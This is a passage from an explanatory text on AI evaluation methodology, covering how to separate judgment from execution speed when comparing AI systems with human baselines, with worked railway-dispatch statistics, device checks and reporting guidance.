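For example, the program may have found a way to send two trains through the same junction a second apart. The plan fails if the switch moves too slowly, and a fast switch doesn't help dispatchers who never think of the plan, so neither speed nor judgment alone earns those 15 points. The clearest way to report the result is to say that better choices alone add 5 points, faster execution alone adds 20, and the combination adds another 15. Someone who needs a single split could average the gains over the two orders in which the improvements can be added, which gives 12.5 points for judgment and 27.5 for speed, but dividing the interaction equally is only a convention.

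An evaluator who measures only three of the four combinations cannot detect the interaction. The Doom experiment by Shin and colleagues, for example, did not include the learned program without delay, as in a game that paused for it. The experiment could therefore use only one of the two possible ways to calculate how much of the gap came from waiting and how much from worse decisions. The other might have given different figures.

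An interaction of zero would mean that the two contributions are additive, at least on this scale. That would suggest they are separate, much as additive delays suggest separate stages in Sternberg's method, but it would not prove it. A timetable so easy that both players score close to 100 with machine execution would also hide an interaction, because the better player would have little room to score higher.

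Interactions are also difficult to measure precisely. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 30 points from session to session, and the evaluator runs 100 independent sessions of each combination. Each average then has a standard error of 3 points. The interaction depends on all four averages, so its standard error is 6 points and its 95% interval is about 3 to 27. For the program's 5-point lead with human execution, the interval is about −3 to 13. The evaluator could conclude that there is probably an interaction, but not that the program chooses better at human speed. Ruling out a lead of zero would take about 280 sessions of each combination. Those sessions should involve many dispatchers, since testing only one would reveal little about the others.

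In some tasks, such as darts, it isn't possible to swap who carries out the decisions. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (2024) discusses a statistical alternative, which estimates a player's decision-making and execution skill together from where the shots land. A tight cluster around a poor target, for example, suggests accurate throwing but a bad choice. The method also accounts for how the best target depends on the player's accuracy. The triple 20 lies between the 1 and the 5, so an inaccurate player may do better to aim elsewhere. These estimates need many throws, a known value for every landing point, and assumptions about how players choose their targets, so they suit darts and billiards better than spreadsheets or medical consultations.

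### Giving a person machine execution

Human judgment with machine execution is the hardest combination to create because a dispatcher's decisions can't control the switches directly. Evaluators can approximate it in three ways.

The dispatcher presses a key as soon as she has decided, and the simulation pauses while she points and clicks. This removes her pointing time from the game but keeps her thinking time, whereas pausing throughout would remove both. She could cheat by pressing the key early and thinking during the pause. To discourage this, the simulator can hide the trains during the pause and show only the track buttons. The evaluator can also compare the length of each pause with her normal pointing time.

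Dictation works well for long answers but not for short commands. At 150 words a minute, saying "twelve to four" takes 1.2 seconds, but the dispatcher needs one second with the mouse.

With **command-level control**, the person gives an order and software carries out the steps. The dispatcher might press one key for each track, and the software would set every switch on the route. However, the software may start to make decisions. If a strategy game has an order to "retreat the damaged units", the software chooses which units count as damaged, and that choice may be part of what makes an expert good. Cognitive task analysis can help by listing the steps that contain decisions, which should be left to the person.

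All three methods need practice sessions, and they should preserve actions that help people think. For example, a Tetris player who points to where the piece should go should still be able to rotate a preview of it as often as she likes. Even then, the result may be too high or too low, because an unfamiliar device lowers the score and extra thinking time raises it.

### Checking the input device

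If a new device changes only execution, people should make equally good decisions with it and with the old one. To test this, an evaluator can give people comparable sets of positions with each device, in random order and with the same time to think, and score only their choices.

Finding no significant difference between devices is not enough, because a small test can miss a large difference. The evaluator should decide beforehand how big a difference would matter. If the judgment effect of interest is 5 points, a change of more than 2 points between devices would be a problem. A measured difference of 0.4 points with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.7 would then pass, but the same difference with an interval from −5 to 6 would be inconclusive. Checking how often people choose the same action with both devices also helps, since two different strategies can earn the same average score.

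*Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* (Waldron, Patrick and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment that fails this check. In it, 72 students rearranged coloured blocks on a grid to match a target pattern. Some moved a block by pressing an arrow key, while others had to type a command such as "move_left_", which took about 2.5 seconds longer. The students who typed needed an average of 35.8 moves per puzzle, compared with 44.6 for those who used arrow keys, and they were less often wrong when they announced that they had finished. People plan more when each move takes more time or effort, and the paper cites an earlier study of a sliding-tile puzzle with the same result.

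Giving people a faster device could therefore make their decisions look worse, and the effect is large enough to matter for benchmarks that count actions. Both groups of students solved the same kind of puzzle and differed only in how they entered their moves. Yet if the typing students' average were the baseline in the ARC-AGI-3 formula, someone who took the arrow-key students' average number of moves would score (35.8 ÷ 44.6)², or about 64%.

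The time people need to look things up also matters. Waldron and colleagues covered the target pattern for some students, who had to move the mouse onto it and wait 2.5 seconds to see it. These students looked at the pattern about 5 times per puzzle and needed 42.4 moves, while students who could always see it looked 49 times and needed 38.0 moves. The students with the covered pattern relied more on memory and apparently planned less well.

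When a device fails the check, the evaluator should report the scores for each device without subtracting one from the other, because the difference combines the effects of faster execution and different decisions. That difference may still be useful to someone choosing a device, but it does not measure how much slow physical execution alone reduces human performance.

### What a report should include

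Readers can rarely make such checks themselves, because published human baselines leave out too much. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They used it to review 115 baselines for general-purpose AI models and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to robustly measure differences between people and AI.

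The audit of image benchmarks by Kang and colleagues found similar gaps. About 28 of the 101 reports gave a human score but not the number of people behind it, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues stress that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the reports. They recommend publishing how long people saw each image, whether they read the question first, the image's size and resolution, the viewing distance, the answer format, the number of people per question and how well they agreed. The answer format alone can have a large effect, as people's accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower with the original two to five answer options than with just two.

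Existing standards cover part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI system's. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another point of reference. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) examines the checklists of two major research venues, ACL and NeurIPS, and finds that 14 of 22 known evaluation problems have no targeted item in either. The checklists' items on human participants cover instructions and pay, but not how quickly the participants could act.

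A comparison that separates speed from judgment needs more detail about time and controls, for both sides.

| Item | For people | For the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped log | Every change on the screen, key press, click and spoken command | Every input, request, response and command |
| Device | Keyboard, mouse or microphone, and the screen | Screen control or direct commands, and how precisely it can aim |
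| Practice | Hours with the task and the device, and whether scores were still rising | Whether it trained under the limits in the test |
| Time limits | Limit per decision and per session, and how many decisions came too late | The same, plus any limit on steps or computation |
| Latency | Delay from the screen and input device | Response times, hardware, network and reasoning setting |
| Decision scores | Quality of choices, separate from the final score | The same measure on the same cases |

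The log matters most because other researchers can use it to try different assumptions. Lindstedt's Tetris software recorded key presses and changes in the game to the millisecond, in enough detail to replay whole games. But a detailed log can still have inaccurate timing. World championship players noticed at once that the software did not behave exactly like the original game, and Lindstedt traced the differences to errors in how it kept time. Experts who try a test beforehand may catch such errors.

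The report should give measured times as well as intended ones. Kang and colleagues meant to show images for 80 milliseconds and checked how long they stayed on the screen. The median was 83.9 milliseconds for online participants and 87.4 in the laboratory, where most images lasted between 69 and 121. A difference of a few milliseconds might matter in a test of brief glimpses or fast reactions, though it hardly matters for a spreadsheet task.

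Finally, the evaluator should report results under several plausible human limits. In the railway example, if different ways of measuring the dispatchers' pointing and clicking give averages between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, the evaluator could test the program over a slightly wider range.

| Execution time | Program's score | Lead over the dispatchers' 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 60 | 10 |
| 1.0 s | 55 | 5 |
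| 1.2 s | 48 | −2 |

If the score falls steadily between the last two rows, the program loses its lead at about 1.14 seconds. Leaving sampling error aside, it stays ahead throughout the measured range, but only narrowly. A critic who thinks dispatchers need 1.2 seconds would conclude that the program falls behind.

### Wording the claim

When reporting the result, the evaluator should name the people, the conditions and the scored decisions. The examples below are mostly based on the railway test.

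| Evidence | Wording that matches it |
|---|---|
| Only the raw scores of 90 and 50 | "The program scored 40 points more than the dispatchers. We do not know how much of this lead came from speed." |
| The program with human execution time, in 100 sessions | "With its commands slowed to human speed, the program scored 5 points more (95% interval −3 to 13). The test does not settle which of them chose better." |
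| All four combinations | "Better choices alone added 5 points and faster execution alone added 20. Another 15 points required both." |
| Several limits | "The program's lead disappears if dispatchers need more than about 1.1 seconds to carry out a choice." |
| The same still positions for both, without a live clock | "With two minutes per position, the program chose better tracks than 30 experienced dispatchers. We did not test live traffic." |
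| People's choices changed with the device | "Dispatchers chose differently with the mouse and with single keys, so we report the two results separately." |

None of these rows supports a phrase such as "superhuman judgment". Even the result on still positions covers only 30 dispatchers, one kind of decision and a particular amount of time. "Chose better tracks than 30 experienced dispatchers" is hardly longer, and a reader can check it. The condition should be in the same sentence as the result, or at least right next to it, because people who quote the result may leave out a qualification three pages later.

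Evaluators need to take the same care when the AI system loses. If a model takes 12 seconds to respond in a game that penalizes waiting, a low score does not justify reporting that "the model cannot play this game." A better report would be "The model scored lower than people in live play, where it took 12 seconds to respond. When the game paused for both, it scored higher." If the evaluator never ran the paused version, the second sentence should instead be "We did not test whether it plays better with more time."
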